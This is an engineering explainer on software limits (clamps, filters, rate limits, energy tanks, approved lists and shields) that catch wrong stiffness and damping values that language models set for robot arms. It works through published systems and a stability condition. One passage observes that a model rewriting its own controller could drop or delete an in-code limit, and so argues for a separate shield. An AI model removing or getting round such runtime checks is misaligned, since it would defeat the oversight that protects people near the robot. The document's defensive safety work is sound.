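# Runtime safety limits on the stiffness and damping that language models set for robots

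## What stiffness and damping do, and how a wrong value causes harm

A robot arm that touches objects or people needs a rule for how hard to push back when something moves it off its target. A common rule makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to the target. Stiffness is the spring's force per metre of displacement, and damping is the damper's force against motion per unit of velocity. Both are gains, which are numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts to an error.

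Engineers have mostly fixed these gains in advance or left them to purpose-built algorithms. Language models, and related models that also take in images, now choose them for some robots, either in control code they write or as numbers they send while the robot moves. Such a model can output 2,000 when the right value is 200, so engineers add runtime limits that correct or refuse a value while the robot is working. How much safety those limits can provide depends largely on the mechanics of a mass on a spring.

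### The spring-damper equation

For motion along a single line the rule is

M·a + D·v + K·x = F

Here x is the displacement from the target in metres, v and a are the velocity and acceleration relative to the target, and F is the external force on the arm, for example from a hand or the edge of a table. *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (Dinc, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation with matrices instead of single numbers, so each direction can have its own values.

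M·a is the part of the force that goes into changing speed. A loaded supermarket trolley, for example, is hard to get moving and equally hard to stop. M is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact in a given direction, and it changes with the arm's pose. A controller can make the robot behave as if M were different only if it has good force measurements. *Choosing Stiffness and Damping for Optimal Impedance Planning* (Pollayil, Angelini and colleagues, 2023) explains that a robot without precise force sensors keeps the inertia of its own links and motors. The values left to choose are therefore usually D and K.

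The damping force, D·v, grows with speed, so the arm yields to a slow push and resists a fast one, like a hydraulic door closer. This force is zero when the arm stands still, however large D is. The stiffness force, K·x, grows with displacement. Doubling the displacement doubles the force, which lasts as long as the arm stays displaced.

### Impedance and admittance control

A machine can follow this equation in two ways. Under impedance control, the controller measures how far and how fast the arm has moved from its target and commands a force. Under admittance control, it measures the force, computes how a virtual mass, spring and damper would move, and commands that motion. *Impedance Space Method* (2025) gives a massless spring, which produces force in response to motion, as the ideal case of impedance control, and a perfectly rigid mass, which moves in response to force, as the ideal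 case of admittance control.

A robot's hardware often determines whether it uses impedance or admittance control. Impedance control requires direct command of joint torques or motor currents, but Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020) point out in *Variable impedance control and learning* that most available robots, especially industrial ones, accept only position or velocity commands. Those robots need admittance control and a force sensor, usually at the end of the arm. According to Ott, Mukherjee and Nakamura in *Unified Impedance and Admittance Control*, the two methods also have complementary strengths in stability and performance. The same stiffness and damping values may therefore work well on one robot and badly on another, even though both nominally follow the same equation.

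In admittance control, the mass M is virtual, so a model can propose it along with the damping D and stiffness K, and can get it wrong too. In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, proposes all three.

### A worked example: 5 kg, 5 cm, two stiffnesses

In this example, an arm has an effective mass of 5 kg and a stiffness of either 200 or 2,000 N/m, and somebody has pushed it 5 cm from its target. The figures below come from the equation alone.

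| | K = 200 N/m | K = 2,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Force needed to hold the arm there, K·x | 10 N | 100 N |
| Natural frequency, √(K/M)/2π | 1.0 Hz | 3.2 Hz |
| Critical damping, 2√(KM) | 63 N·s/m | 200 N·s/m |
| Time to return to within 1 mm, at critical damping | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The natural frequency is the rate at which the arm would swing back and forth without damping. Critical damping is the least damping that lets a released arm return to its target without swinging past it. Pollayil and colleagues write this condition as K = D²/4M and design for it because it gives the fastest return without oscillation.

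Multiplying the stiffness by ten multiplies the force by ten, but the damping needed to match it rises only by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The right damping therefore depends on the stiffness and on M. A model gets the damping wrong if it multiplies both values by ten or if it raises only the stiffness.

### How a value can be wrong

The most obvious error is too much stiffness. If an object blocks the 5 kg arm 5 cm short of its target, the arm comes to rest pushing steadily on the object with 100 N instead of 10 N. Hogan and Buerger (2005) argue in *Impedance and Interaction Control* that an arm should generally be kept soft where it may meet something unexpected, because lower forces protect both the object and the robot.

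Too little stiffness can cause harm, as can too much. A steady 10 N load shifts the arm by 5 mm at 2,000 N/m but by 5 cm at 200 N/m, which is enough to miss a socket or tip a cup. Pollayil and colleagues show both problems on ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose torso they held in place by impedance control. With low gains, a constant outside force pushed the robot off its reference position and it fell. With high gains, it withstood the force, but contact with its surroundings then unsettled it until two of its legs lost support.

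Low stiffness is not always the cautious setting, especially when a robot pushes with a tool. Hogan and Buerger describe pushing on a surface with a rigid stick. The push makes any small tilt worse, so the hand has to supply a sideways stiffness that increases with the force. In a simple model where the tip acts as a hinge, that stiffness must exceed the pushing force divided by the length of the stick. Pressing with 50 N on a 10 cm screwdriver therefore requires more than 500 N/m, and at 200 N/m the screwdriver slips away sideways.

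Too little damping lets the arm overshoot. In the worked example, suppose a model raises the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m but keeps the damping at 63 N·s/m, which was critical at the lower stiffness. The damping is now about a third of critical, and on release the arm swings roughly 1.8 cm past its target, into space that a planner may have assumed to be free. Contact makes the problem worse because the surface adds its own stiffness. If the softer, critically damped arm touches an undamped surface with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the combined system has only about a tenth of the damping it needs to avoid ringing. In real controllers, which have delays and filters, ringing can turn into instability. *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* (2020) cites work by Tsumugiwa and co-workers that traced instability in human-robot contact mainly to a stiffer environment,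 and reports that more damping can restore stability.

Adding damping can also cause problems, though. With damping of 200 N·s/m and stiffness of 200 N/m, the arm takes nearly 4 seconds to come back to within 1 mm, instead of 0.9 seconds (worked example). A digital controller also computes the damping force from a slightly old velocity measurement, so a large enough D can push the arm backwards before the next measurement and worsen the shaking it should have stopped.

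Finally, a reasonable value can cause harm if it arrives at the wrong time. Large models respond slowly relative to how fast contact happens, and Cao and colleagues warn that a delayed prediction can change the arm's compliance just when it should stay fixed. A stiffness meant for free motion may take effect after the arm has touched metal. Raising K while the spring is stretched also adds energy that did not come from anyone pushing the arm. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) reports a similar effect at start-up. A comparison controller set the arm moving fast, whereas the method under test phased in the spring only as the human operator supplied the energy.

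### Passivity and stored energy

Most of these errors are harder to rule out because engineers usually don't know what the arm is about to touch, and stability in free air is a poor guide to stability in contact. Hogan and Buerger give two examples of robots that are stable alone but can become unstable when they touch something with no source of energy. The first has a motion controller that adds up past error and corrects for it. This controller is stable as long as the gain on the accumulated error stays below a bound that is inversely proportional to the robot's mass. Gripping an object adds the object's mass to the robot's and lowers the bound, so a heavy enough object always makes the robot unstable. The second robot has some flexibility in its structure and a controller that feeds back measured force. It becomes unstable against a spring of 100 N/m, which is far softer than a table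 top.

Passivity is the property that excludes this. A passive system never gives out more energy than was put into it or stored at the start. Springs, masses and dampers are passive, and so is anything built from them by lossless connections. Hogan and Buerger report Colgate's result that a robot must be passive to interact stably with every passive environment. Intuitively, two passive systems in contact can only pass energy back and forth, so the total can never grow. Colgate's argument also yields a test for passivity. A robot is passive if no spring or mass, of any size, can destabilise it. Passivity is attractive as a safety criterion because it requires no description of the surface, the tool or the person. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano give the same reason for using it in work with people, whose dynamics no one can write down beforehand.

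To check for passivity one needs an account of the energy. For the spring-damper arm the stored energy is

½Kx² + ½Mv²

the first part in the spring and the second in the motion. With M and K constant, the equation of motion makes this quantity change at the rate F·v − D·v². The first term is the power that the outside world puts in through the point of contact. The second is what the damper burns off, and it can only reduce the total. So any constant positive K and D give a passive arm, at least as long as the real controller reproduces the equation. In the worked example, the arm held at 5 cm stores 0.25 J at 200 N/m and 2.5 J at 2,000 N/m. Released with no damping at all, it would pass its target at 0.3 m/s in the soft case and 1 m/s in the stiff one.

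Both of those arms are passive, but Hogan and Buerger note that a passive robot may in principle be infinitely stiff. High stiffness can help performance, but it can also endanger anyone in the robot's way. Cao and colleagues point out that passivity constrains the exchange of energy but does not limit the peak force.

Cruz Neto, Shime and Boaventura (2026) observe in *Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation* that common admittance designs reproduce the target equation only approximately. They also observe that with some inner controllers, passivity holds only if the target stiffness is no greater than the stiffness of the surface.

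Passivity can also be stricter than a task needs, because it guards against every passive environment, including ones the robot will never meet. *Towards High-Payload Admittance Control for Manual Guidance with Environmental Contact* (2022) lists alternatives, including stability proofs that assume a model of the environment. *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* explains that known bounds on the stiffness and mass of a human arm also allow looser conditions. These looser criteria no longer guarantee stability if the assumption about the environment is false. For a robot whose gains come from a language model and whose next contact is unpredictable, passivity seems the more sensible default, provided that something else limits the force.

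### Three views on limiting a model's choices

Engineers disagree about whether to limit the values of stiffness and damping, changes in those values, or their predicted effects. The simplest approach sets a minimum and maximum for each gain before the robot runs, often with a cap on how fast the gain may change. The open-source controller that Mayr and Salt-Ducaju (2022) describe in *A C++ Implementation of a Cartesian Impedance Controller for Robotic Manipulators* is close to this. It smooths new stiffness and damping values, can clip them to the user's limits, and can cap the jump in torque between commands. A second approach limits changes in gain with an energy tank, a running tally that rises as the robot dissipates energy and falls with every change of gain that adds energy. Cao and colleagues combine the two approaches, clipping the model's proposals to fixed ranges and then using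 a tank to limit increases in mass and stiffness. Dinc and colleagues object that tanks can make the motion jitter, need careful tuning, and block every energy-adding change once they are empty. A third approach is to check proposed values against a model of the robot, much as Pollayil and colleagues look for the lowest stiffness and damping that keep the predicted worst-case deviation within a bound. Such a check can tell a harmless high value from a dangerous one, but only as well as the model matches the robot. Dinc and colleagues, whose own method also relies on a model, have to assume that they know the robot's dynamics accurately. Engineers also disagree about how much the limiting software must know about the robot and its surroundings, and how much useful behaviour they should be willing to give up for safety.

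## How language models come to choose these values

The problems a runtime limit has to catch depend on how a model's stiffness and damping values reach the controller. In the slowest arrangement, a language model writes a program that an engineer can read before the robot runs it. In the fastest, the model sends new values about once a second, possibly while the arm is touching something, and nobody reviews them first.

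### Programs written before the robot moves

In *GenCHiP*, Burns, Jain and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) write short Python programs for inserting pegs, routing cables and plugging in connectors. GPT-4 worked from a written description of the task and the available functions. The robot was a UR5e, an arm that takes position commands, so the programs used admittance control. Each contact movement was a call to one function, in which GPT-4 could set the target position, a maximum stiffness for each direction and rotation, a virtual mass and a force at which the movement should stop. The controller's software derived the damping.

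It is hard to tell from Burns and colleagues' paper which stiffness values GPT-4 tended to choose. The one complete program in the paper pulls a cable out of a channel in four movements, each with a target and a stopping force but no stiffness. The examples in the prompt also left stiffness out, so GPT-4 may have followed them, and the arm presumably used default values. The stopping force works like a force monitor, but GPT-4 chose the threshold itself, so if it misjudges the task, it can get both the movement and the safeguard wrong.

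In a TU Wien thesis, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Parametrization and Code Generation of Impedance Controllers*, Resch (2025) had a model set many more values. The thesis used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, to program two simulated Franka arms to carry boxes and wipe a floor with a sponge. An engineer types in the task and the object's position and size, and o3 replies with a MATLAB program. For every millisecond, the program generates a position and four stiffness values for each arm, with one value for each direction and one for all rotations. A 15-second task therefore needs about 120,000 stiffness values (4 values × 2 arms × 15,000 milliseconds). The model splits the task into phases such as approaching, lifting and retreating, and chooses settings for each phase instead of picking every value individually. It also sets the stiffness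 of a virtual spring that squeezes the two hands together around a box. The controller computes each arm's damping from the stiffness and the arm's inertia.

Most of the numbers come from Resch's prompt, which lists about 10,000 N/m for movement through free space, 5,000 for contact with something soft, 1,000 for contact with something stiff such as a wooden table, and 100 along the line on which the two hands squeeze an object. These values are large. At 10,000 N/m, an arm held 5 cm from its target would exert a force of 500 N (worked example). Resch ran the Franka experiments only in simulation, and warns that the values for the spring between the hands probably do not carry over to real objects.

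Resch also ran a version on a real robot, SoftBank's humanoid Pepper, with the older model o1. For every tenth of a second, o1 set one stiffness per arm on a scale from 1 to 5 N·m/rad (torque per radian of joint rotation). Both robots wiped a surface with a sponge, and the two sets of values show how much choice the prompts leave the models. On Pepper, o1 lowered the stiffness from 5 to 1, the prompt's value for a stiff surface, when the sponge reached the table. In the Franka simulation, o3 lowered the stiffness along the wiping direction from 10,000 to only 5,000 N/m. This also follows the prompt, because a separate rule for two arms holding an object together sets 5,000 in the direction of movement and leaves the remaining direction at 10,000. If o3 kept to this rule, any downward pressure on the sponge was applied at the highest stiffness on the list. The prompt does not specify which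 rule takes priority, so comparing o3's values with the prompt would not have revealed a mistake.

The engineer is the main check in this arrangement. Resch presents the system as a copilot for people who know robotics, who can reply to o3 in plain language when something looks wrong. The software passes the stiffness values straight to the controller. o3 took about two to four minutes to answer, which is too slow for any correction during contact.

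### Values sent while the robot moves

To change gains during a task, other groups use smaller models and ask them for far fewer numbers.

In *SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025), the model describes the scene, and software uses that description to select stored stiffness and damping values. Molmo-7B, a small vision-language model, receives images from the head camera of a Unitree G1 humanoid and fills in a fixed form with details such as the task, the main object, whether the object is fragile, and whether a person is present. Software converts the form into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the nearest match among 16 stored scenarios. Each scenario has a stiffness and a damping value for each of 14 arm joints, plus a speed. The team had tested every stored set on the robot and compared it with published guidance on contact forces and speeds around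 people. The robot switches to a cautious default setting if the best match is weak, two matches are nearly tied, or the connection to the server drops.

The camera sends one or two images a second, and getting from an image to new gains can take up to 1.4 seconds. Meanwhile, the robot's own computer keeps controlling the joints 50 times a second with the last valid gains. This arrangement is similar to one Resch suggests for future work, in which the model estimates an object's weight, friction and stiffness and ordinary software computes the gains.

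*OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to set stiffness and damping values directly. About once a second on the real arm, the model (GPT-4o-mini in the simulations) receives the instruction, the hand's velocity, the measured contact force and a label for the current phase (free motion, approaching, contact or retreat). An earlier query to a vision-language model produces that label from the camera image and the same measurements. The prompt also includes five records from earlier successful runs as examples, each with the gains in use at that moment. The model returns three stiffness and three damping values, one of each per direction, and a controller running 1,000 times a second applies them.

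The software chooses the five records by finding runs with a similar instruction and the same phase, then ranking them by the cosine similarity of their forces, torques and velocities. The weakness of this method is that cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A 2 N touch and a 25 N shove in the same direction therefore count as a perfect match on force (worked example). The prompt includes the recorded forces, so the model's output could reflect the difference, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether it does. The system also adds its own successful runs to the collection. A run counts as successful if the force stayed below a maximum and the task finished in time, so a setting that produced a force within a newton of the maximum is added in the same way as a gentle one.

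The later *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar gain-setting model to an existing vision-language-action model. The vision-language-action model decides about three times a second where the hand should go. A separate vision-language model, such as GPT-4o-mini, proposes stiffness and damping about once a second from two camera images, the instruction and the measured force. The controller again runs at 1,000 Hz, so each set of gains covers about three movement decisions and a thousand control updates. Before the gains reach the controller, software multiplies the proposed stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1 that falls when the measured force is too high. The software also computes the damping itself.

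A vision-language-action model can also output the gains together with the motion, as PaCo-VLA does. Such a model has to learn normal stiffness values from its training data, whereas the models above can get them from a prompt.

### How good the numbers are

Researchers mostly score whether the task succeeded and rarely whether the gains were right, so there is little evidence on how well language models choose them. Resch comes closest to counting wrong values. In 15 attempts at carrying a cardboard box, o3 made eight syntax errors, set the stiffness wrongly three times and produced a wrong trajectory three times. In the sponge task, it made eight syntax errors, produced six wrong trajectories and set the stiffness wrongly twice. All 15 box attempts succeeded with at most two rounds of feedback. DeepSeek's R1 did worse in a brief test of the sponge task, succeeding in two of five attempts,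 and Resch names stiffness as one of its difficulties.

Wrong stiffness was the rarer fault, but it seems more worrying. A syntax error stops the program before the robot moves, whereas a program with the wrong stiffness runs normally, so somebody has to spot the problem. "Wrong" here presumably means that the values departed from the prompt's rules, so the count does not show whether 1,000 N/m is a good stiffness for touching a table.

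On the Pepper robot, o1 was supposed to estimate an object's weight and choose a clamping force to match. Resch found that it chose the force for the lightest class of objects in every two-armed test. Resch attributes this to the long prompt, which often led the model to skip the weight estimate. This error is easier to miss because the chosen force was always a valid entry in the prompt's list.

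**Repeatability.** Burns and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. They still generated five programs per task and evaluated the best one, so their success rates are for the best of five programs. OpenAI's reasoning models do not let users change the temperature. In Resch's tests, o3 produced different plans for the same request. Sometimes it pushed the box to the middle before lifting it, and sometimes it lifted it directly. Results also varied by day, and on one day both attempts at the sponge task failed. Neither Resch nor Burns and colleagues report how much the stiffness values themselves vary when the same request is repeated, and there is no such figure for OmniVIC either. One could easily measure this without moving a robot, by sending the same scene to the model a hundred times and plotting the answers.

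SafeHumanoid is more predictable in one respect, because the same completed form always leads to the same stored gains. Its weak point is the form, because if Molmo misses a hand at the edge of the image, the nearest match may well be a scenario with nobody present. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the gains changed in the right direction in all six of their tasks, including one with a pin, which was not in the database. They do not report how often the system picks the wrong scenario.

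**Dependence on examples.** GPT-4 needed no examples to insert pegs, but without examples it failed in all ten evaluations for cable routing and connector insertion. With three examples of how to call the functions, it succeeded in ten out of ten for cable routing and nine out of ten for connector insertion. Burns and colleagues attribute the failures partly to GPT-4 writing loops that the software could not handle. They add that the tasks required forces within a narrow range, which GPT-4 could not infer from the description. In a separate test on removing a cable, they added hints until most other errors went away, and the most common remaining error was a wrong force value. GPT-4 seems to have been better at planning movements than at choosing numerical values.

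OmniVIC offers some evidence that a model can do more than copy the gains from retrieved examples. In simulation, the robot succeeded 1.59 times as often when the model adapted those gains to the current situation as when the software applied them directly. Zhang and colleagues did not test the model choosing gains without examples, so how much the examples help is unknown.

Models also seem to take the scale of their values from the prompt. Resch's prompt lists 1,000 N/m as low stiffness, while OmniVIC's prompt gives it as the maximum for a real Franka arm. The arms belong to the same family, but the highest values in the two prompts differ by a factor of ten. The words "stiff" and "soft" do not indicate which scale applies, so reusing a prompt on another setup could produce values that look orderly but are ten times too high.

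**Wrong contact phase.** In both systems by Zhang and colleagues, the model is meant to set the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact. If it mistakes contact for free motion, it will tend to choose the highest stiffness just as the arm touches something. With OmniVIC's range of 300 to 1,000 N/m, an arm blocked 5 cm short of its target would then push with 50 N instead of 15 N (worked example). OmniVIC also uses the phase label to select the model's five examples, so a wrong label both misdescribes the situation and selects examples that reinforce the error.

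It is unclear how often this happens, and the OmniVIC experiments include no error rate for the labels. In the CompliantVLA-adaptor paper, Zhang and colleagues write that vision-language models cannot reliably detect contact from images alone, especially when something blocks the view. They therefore add force readings to the query, as OmniVIC does. The readings should help once the arm is pressing on something, but less just before contact, when there is no force to measure.

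The prompt for CompliantVLA-adaptor asks for damping values at 10 to 20% of the stiffness values. But critical damping grows with the square root of stiffness, so damping should not scale in proportion to stiffness. In a worked example with the 5 kg arm, the rule gives 20 to 40 N·s/m at a stiffness of 200 N/m, where critical damping is 63 N·s/m, so the arm would overshoot. At 2,000 N/m, the rule gives 200 to 400 N·s/m, where critical damping is 200 N·s/m, so the arm could have twice the damping it needs.

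The mistake does no harm in this system because the software discards the model's damping and computes its own from the stiffness and the effective mass. Zhang and colleagues call the result critical damping, but their formula gives 70% of the critical value. An arm released 5 cm from its target would therefore overshoot by about 2 mm (worked example). OmniVIC uses the model's damping, so a bad ratio could reach the arm.

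All these models were available by the spring of 2025, and most are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Newer models would very likely write fewer broken programs and skip fewer instructions. Resch saw an improvement from o1 to o3, though not in speed. It is less clear that newer models would choose much better gains. If the input leaves out the arm's effective mass, the hardness of the surface or the force the task can tolerate, a more capable model still has to guess, although its guesses may be better.

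### Ranges in the prompt and ranges in software

An engineer can state the allowed range for stiffness or damping in the prompt, which the model may not follow, or enforce it in software, which stops any value outside the range from reaching the robot. Some papers do not make clear which of the two they describe.

| System | What the prompt gives the model | What the software does with the answer |
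|---|---|---|
| GenCHiP, Burns and colleagues | In the printed example, a range for the stopping force and none for stiffness | Derives the damping; no described limit on stiffness |
| Copilot for two arms, Resch | Typical values from 100 to 10,000 N/m for the Franka arms | Computes the damping and passes the stiffness on unchanged |
| SafeHumanoid, Mahmoud and colleagues | A form about the scene, with no gains in it | Selects one of 16 tested sets or a cautious default |
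| OmniVIC, Zhang and colleagues | 300 to 1,000 N/m on the real arm | Applies the stiffness and damping; no described clipping step |
| CompliantVLA-adaptor, Zhang and colleagues | A range suited to the robot | Scales the stiffness by 0.2 to 1 and recomputes the damping |

Resch's range is the loosest of these. The prompt gives its numbers as typical reference values and places the user's command above its constraints, so a model asked for a very firm push could set a stiffness above 10,000 N/m without breaking any instruction. Resch's error counts also show that a model can get stiffness wrong even with the reference values in its prompt. It is unclear from the thesis whether those wrong values were outside the listed range or were listed values used in the wrong phase. A fixed range enforced at runtime would catch only the values outside it.

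It is less clear what OmniVIC does with a value outside the range. Zhang and colleagues write that the robot remains stable given "bounded, filtered gains" and a bounded update rate, but their description of the method has no step that bounds or filters the model's output. Without such a step, the stability claim depends on the model's output following the prompt. The code they released may contain one, and PaCo-VLA and the controller by Mayr and Salt-Ducaju show that it would be easy to add.

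CompliantVLA-adaptor changes the model's stiffness in software, but only relative to the value the model proposed. As a worked example, suppose the right stiffness is 200 N/m and the model outputs 2,000 N/m. The strongest reduction brings this down to 400 N/m, so at a displacement of 5 cm the arm pushes with 20 N instead of 100 N, which is still twice the intended force. If the model outputs 10,000 N/m, the reduced value is 2,000 N/m. The reduction also begins only after the measured force has risen, so it cannot soften the first moment of an impact. A firm upper limit on stiffness would need an absolute number, and the method as described has one only in the prompt.

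SafeHumanoid has the strictest arrangement because the model can send only values that someone has already tried, but this leaves it few sets of values to choose from. Nine of the 16 scenarios have no person in them and the other seven have a visible hand, so none specifically covers a face or torso close to the arm. The checks for admitting a set to the database also look at one set at a time, while the robot switches between sets as people come and go. Switching from a soft set to a stiff one while the arm is pressing against something adds energy to the spring, even though both sets passed their tests.

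## The case for fixed limits on each value

To enforce a fixed range, software compares each stiffness or damping value the model proposes with a stored minimum and maximum, and replaces any value outside them with the nearer of the two. With a stiffness range of 200 to 2,000 N/m, a proposal of 10,000 N/m becomes 2,000 N/m, whether the error came from a misread image or a misplaced decimal point. The check takes far less than a millisecond and needs no force sensor or estimate of the arm's mass. It also doesn't rely on the model being trustworthy, so an engineer can swap one model for another and keep the same protection.

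People can also check the limits before the robot moves. libiiwa's *ROS & ROS2*, the manual page for an interface to KUKA's iiwa arms, lists a range for almost every setting, including 0 to 5,000 N/m for stiffness along a straight line. It gives one damping range as 0.3 to 0.1, presumably a misprint for 0.3 to 1.0. A careful reader can spot that in seconds, while a comparable mistake inside an optimiser would take much longer to find.

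*Control and Learning of Compliant Manipulation Skills* (Kronander, 2015) gives another reason to prefer rules that depend only on the gains. An engineer can test a planned sequence of gains against such a rule in advance and, if it passes, know that the robot will apply it unchanged. The engineer can't know this with methods that respond to the robot's state, such as energy tanks, because the result depends on who pushes the arm and when.

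Fixed limits are also well established. In Abu-Dakka and Saveriano's general scheme for learned gains, software clips the gains or slows their changes before the controller uses them. Language models are a new source of gains, but the same software can limit the gains they set.

### Clamping, filtering and rate limits

The open-source controller by Mayr and Salt-Ducaju has the usual parts: a program can send it a new stiffness, damping, target position or desired force at any time, and a filter smooths each of these. At every update, the applied value moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the requested one. The user sets that fraction by choosing what share of a change should be complete after a given time.

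Suppose the controller updates 1,000 times a second and the user wants 95% of any change to be complete after half a second. The filter then closes about 0.6% of the remaining gap at each update. If the requested stiffness jumps from 200 to 2,000 N/m, the applied stiffness rises by about 11 N/m in the first millisecond, then more and more slowly, and reaches 1,910 N/m after half a second. This kind of filter does not cap how fast a value changes, because a jump twice as large proceeds twice as fast.

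The next part is the clamp, which holds stiffness, damping and desired force between a minimum and a maximum. Placing it before the filter prevents a mistaken request from raising stiffness too quickly and delaying the correction. Suppose the model wrongly requests 10,000 N/m and the maximum is 2,000. If the clamp comes first, the filter raises stiffness to 2,000 over half a second. If the filter comes first, its output rises toward 10,000 and passes 2,000 after only 34 milliseconds. The output keeps rising while the clamp holds the arm at 2,000, so when the model corrects its request to 200 N/m, the arm can stay at maximum stiffness for almost another 0.3 seconds (worked example).

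Finally, the controller can cap how much the commanded joint torques change from one update to the next. This does not directly limit how fast the gains change. When the arm is at rest on its target, the spring force is zero at any stiffness, so the stiffness could jump from 200 to 2,000 N/m without changing the torque. The cap also applies when torque is falling, so if the model lowers the stiffness because the arm is pressing on somebody, the cap slows the drop in force.

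In *Impedance Adaptation by Reinforcement Learning with Contact Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2022), Chang, Haninger and colleagues limited the gains themselves. They trained a control policy by trial and error to choose the stiffness of a Franka arm under admittance control, for tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. To keep contact stable, they held the stiffness along each axis between 20 and 2,000 N/m and its change below 40 N/m per step. The virtual mass was 5 kg. The software computed critical damping from the stiffness, so the policy could not choose damping that was poorly matched to it.

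Separate limits on stiffness and damping can still allow a poorly matched pair. For example, a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a damping of 20 N·s/m may both be within their ranges, but for a 5 kg arm that damping is a tenth of the critical value. If released 5 cm from its target, the arm would swing about 3.6 cm past it. libiiwa takes damping as a unitless number from 0.1 to 1.0, presumably a fraction of critical damping. If so, the actual damping changes with the stiffness, but the lowest permitted setting would still give the same 3.6 cm overshoot.

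The limit of 40 N/m per step is stricter when steps are longer. Raising stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m takes at least 45 steps. That is 45 milliseconds if each step is one cycle of the arm's 1,000 Hz interface, but 4.5 seconds if the policy acts ten times a second (worked example). An engineer who reuses the limit on another robot should first convert it to N/m per second.

### Lists of approved settings

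The strictest fixed limit is a list of complete settings from which the model must choose. SafeHumanoid works this way, with 16 tested sets. A list rules out intermediate values and untested pairings of stiffness and damping. Unlike a continuous range, it also makes the number of possible switches between settings finite. Sixteen settings allow 240 switches, which engineers could test in simulation at several displacements (worked example).

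The drawback is that the right setting may not be on the list. OmniVIC's comparison between applying retrieved gains directly and letting the model adapt them gives some idea of how much this could lower the success rate, although Zhang and colleagues did not design it for this purpose. The gains came from about 200 records of steps that had stayed within the force limit. When the model adapted them, the robot succeeded in 61.4% of simulated attempts. That was 1.59 times the rate for direct application, which must therefore have been roughly 39%. The robot's original controller, with a constant stiffness of 150 N/m, succeeded in 27%.

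Choosing from past settings therefore seems to have worked better than one constant setting, but much worse than free adjustment. Zhang and colleagues report that applying retrieved settings directly often failed during contact, when the retrieved example was similar to the situation but didn't quite fit it. A list that engineers had reviewed and tested might do better than one filled automatically, but it would probably still lack suitable settings for some contact situations, because small differences in geometry matter most during contact.

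### Where the limit has to sit

A fixed limit protects the robot only if the model cannot change it. If a language model writes the control program and the limit is inside that program, the model may omit the limit, give it the wrong units or delete it in the next version. The limit belongs in a shield, software between the model and the controller that applies the same rules to every proposed value, whatever its source, and corrects any that break them.

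In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a complete Python controller for a simulated UR5e arm, observed its failures and rewrote it between attempts. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions. Claude Code would have had to keep any limit written into the controller each time it rewrote the code.

Kumar instead applied the limits to whatever the current program returned. Software clipped each movement command to between −2 and 2 and each gripper command to between −1 and 1. It tested new code in isolation before use and went back to the last working controller if the code did not load. If the program raised an error while running, the software sent a zero action. Kumar also lists "bounded rewrites" as a safety mechanism, but this is only an instruction asking the model to make targeted changes. The clipping works even if the model ignores that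 instruction.

Kumar limited movements, but stiffness needs a different response to errors. A zero movement command usually makes an arm stay where it is. Zero stiffness removes the spring-like force that holds the arm at its target, so the arm may drift or fail at its task. Falling back to the last valid gains or to a tested default makes more sense than setting stiffness to zero. The shield should also run separately from the generated program, ideally on the robot's own control computer, because Python code can often overwrite other Python code in the same process.

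### Are bounded, filtered gains enough?

Zhang and colleagues claim that OmniVIC stays stable with "bounded, filtered gains and a bounded update rate". Their claim relies on standard assumptions for variable impedance control, and they give no proof and no numerical values for the filter.

The claim that limiting each value keeps a robot stable is too strong as a general statement. In *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control*, Kronander and Billard (2016) point out that the usual stability proof assumes constant gains. When the gains vary, an arm can become unstable even while holding a position and touching nothing. In a simulated example from Kronander's thesis, a 10 kg mass with damping of 1 N·s/m was unstable even though its stiffness varied smoothly and stayed between 2 and 22 N/m. This can happen when stiffness rises while the spring is stretched and falls as the mass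 passes its target, because the mass then gains energy with each swing.

Raising the damping to 4 N·s/m and the average stiffness from 12 to 18 N/m removed the instability. The example's initial damping was only about 5% of the critical value, and Kronander says such instability is rare in practice. He objects mainly to the common advice that gains should change "slowly enough", because it doesn't give engineers a number to put in the software.

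### A condition that gives the number

Kronander and Billard's condition supplies that number for free motion, with no outside force on the arm. The starting point is the stored energy, ½Kx² + ½Mv². When stiffness varies, this changes at the rate

−D·v² + ½(dK/dt)·x²

The first term is the damper's loss, which falls to zero whenever the arm stops, for example at the end of a swing. The second is the energy that rising stiffness adds, and it is largest when the arm is furthest from its target. The total can therefore grow for a while even if the arm eventually settles, so it cannot prove stability. Kronander replaces it with a related quantity,

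½M(v + αx)² + ½(K + αD − α²M)x²

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. With constant M, the equation of motion makes this quantity change at the rate

−(D − αM)v² − ½(2αK − dK/dt − α·dD/dt)x²

If neither bracket is ever negative, the quantity can never grow. The motion is then stable as long as a single α satisfies both of these inequalities at all times:

D ≥ αM

2αK ≥ dK/dt + α·dD/dt

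If the second inequality is strict, the arm also returns to its target. This inequality includes the rate of change of damping because damping that rises too quickly can stop the arm before it reaches the target. The best α is the largest that the first inequality permits, which is the lowest damping divided by the mass.

As a worked example, take M = 5 kg and a constant damping of 100 N·s/m. Then α can be 20, and the stiffness may rise at up to 40K per second. This is 8,000 N/m per second at a stiffness of 200 N/m and 80,000 at 2,000. Stiffness that always rises at the maximum rate grows exponentially, and going from 200 to 2,000 N/m takes ln(10)/40, or 0.058 seconds. Other choices of damping give longer times:

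| Damping of the 5 kg arm | Shortest permitted rise from 200 to 2,000 N/m |
|---|---|
| Constant, 100 N·s/m | 0.058 s |
| Constant, 20 N·s/m | 0.29 s |
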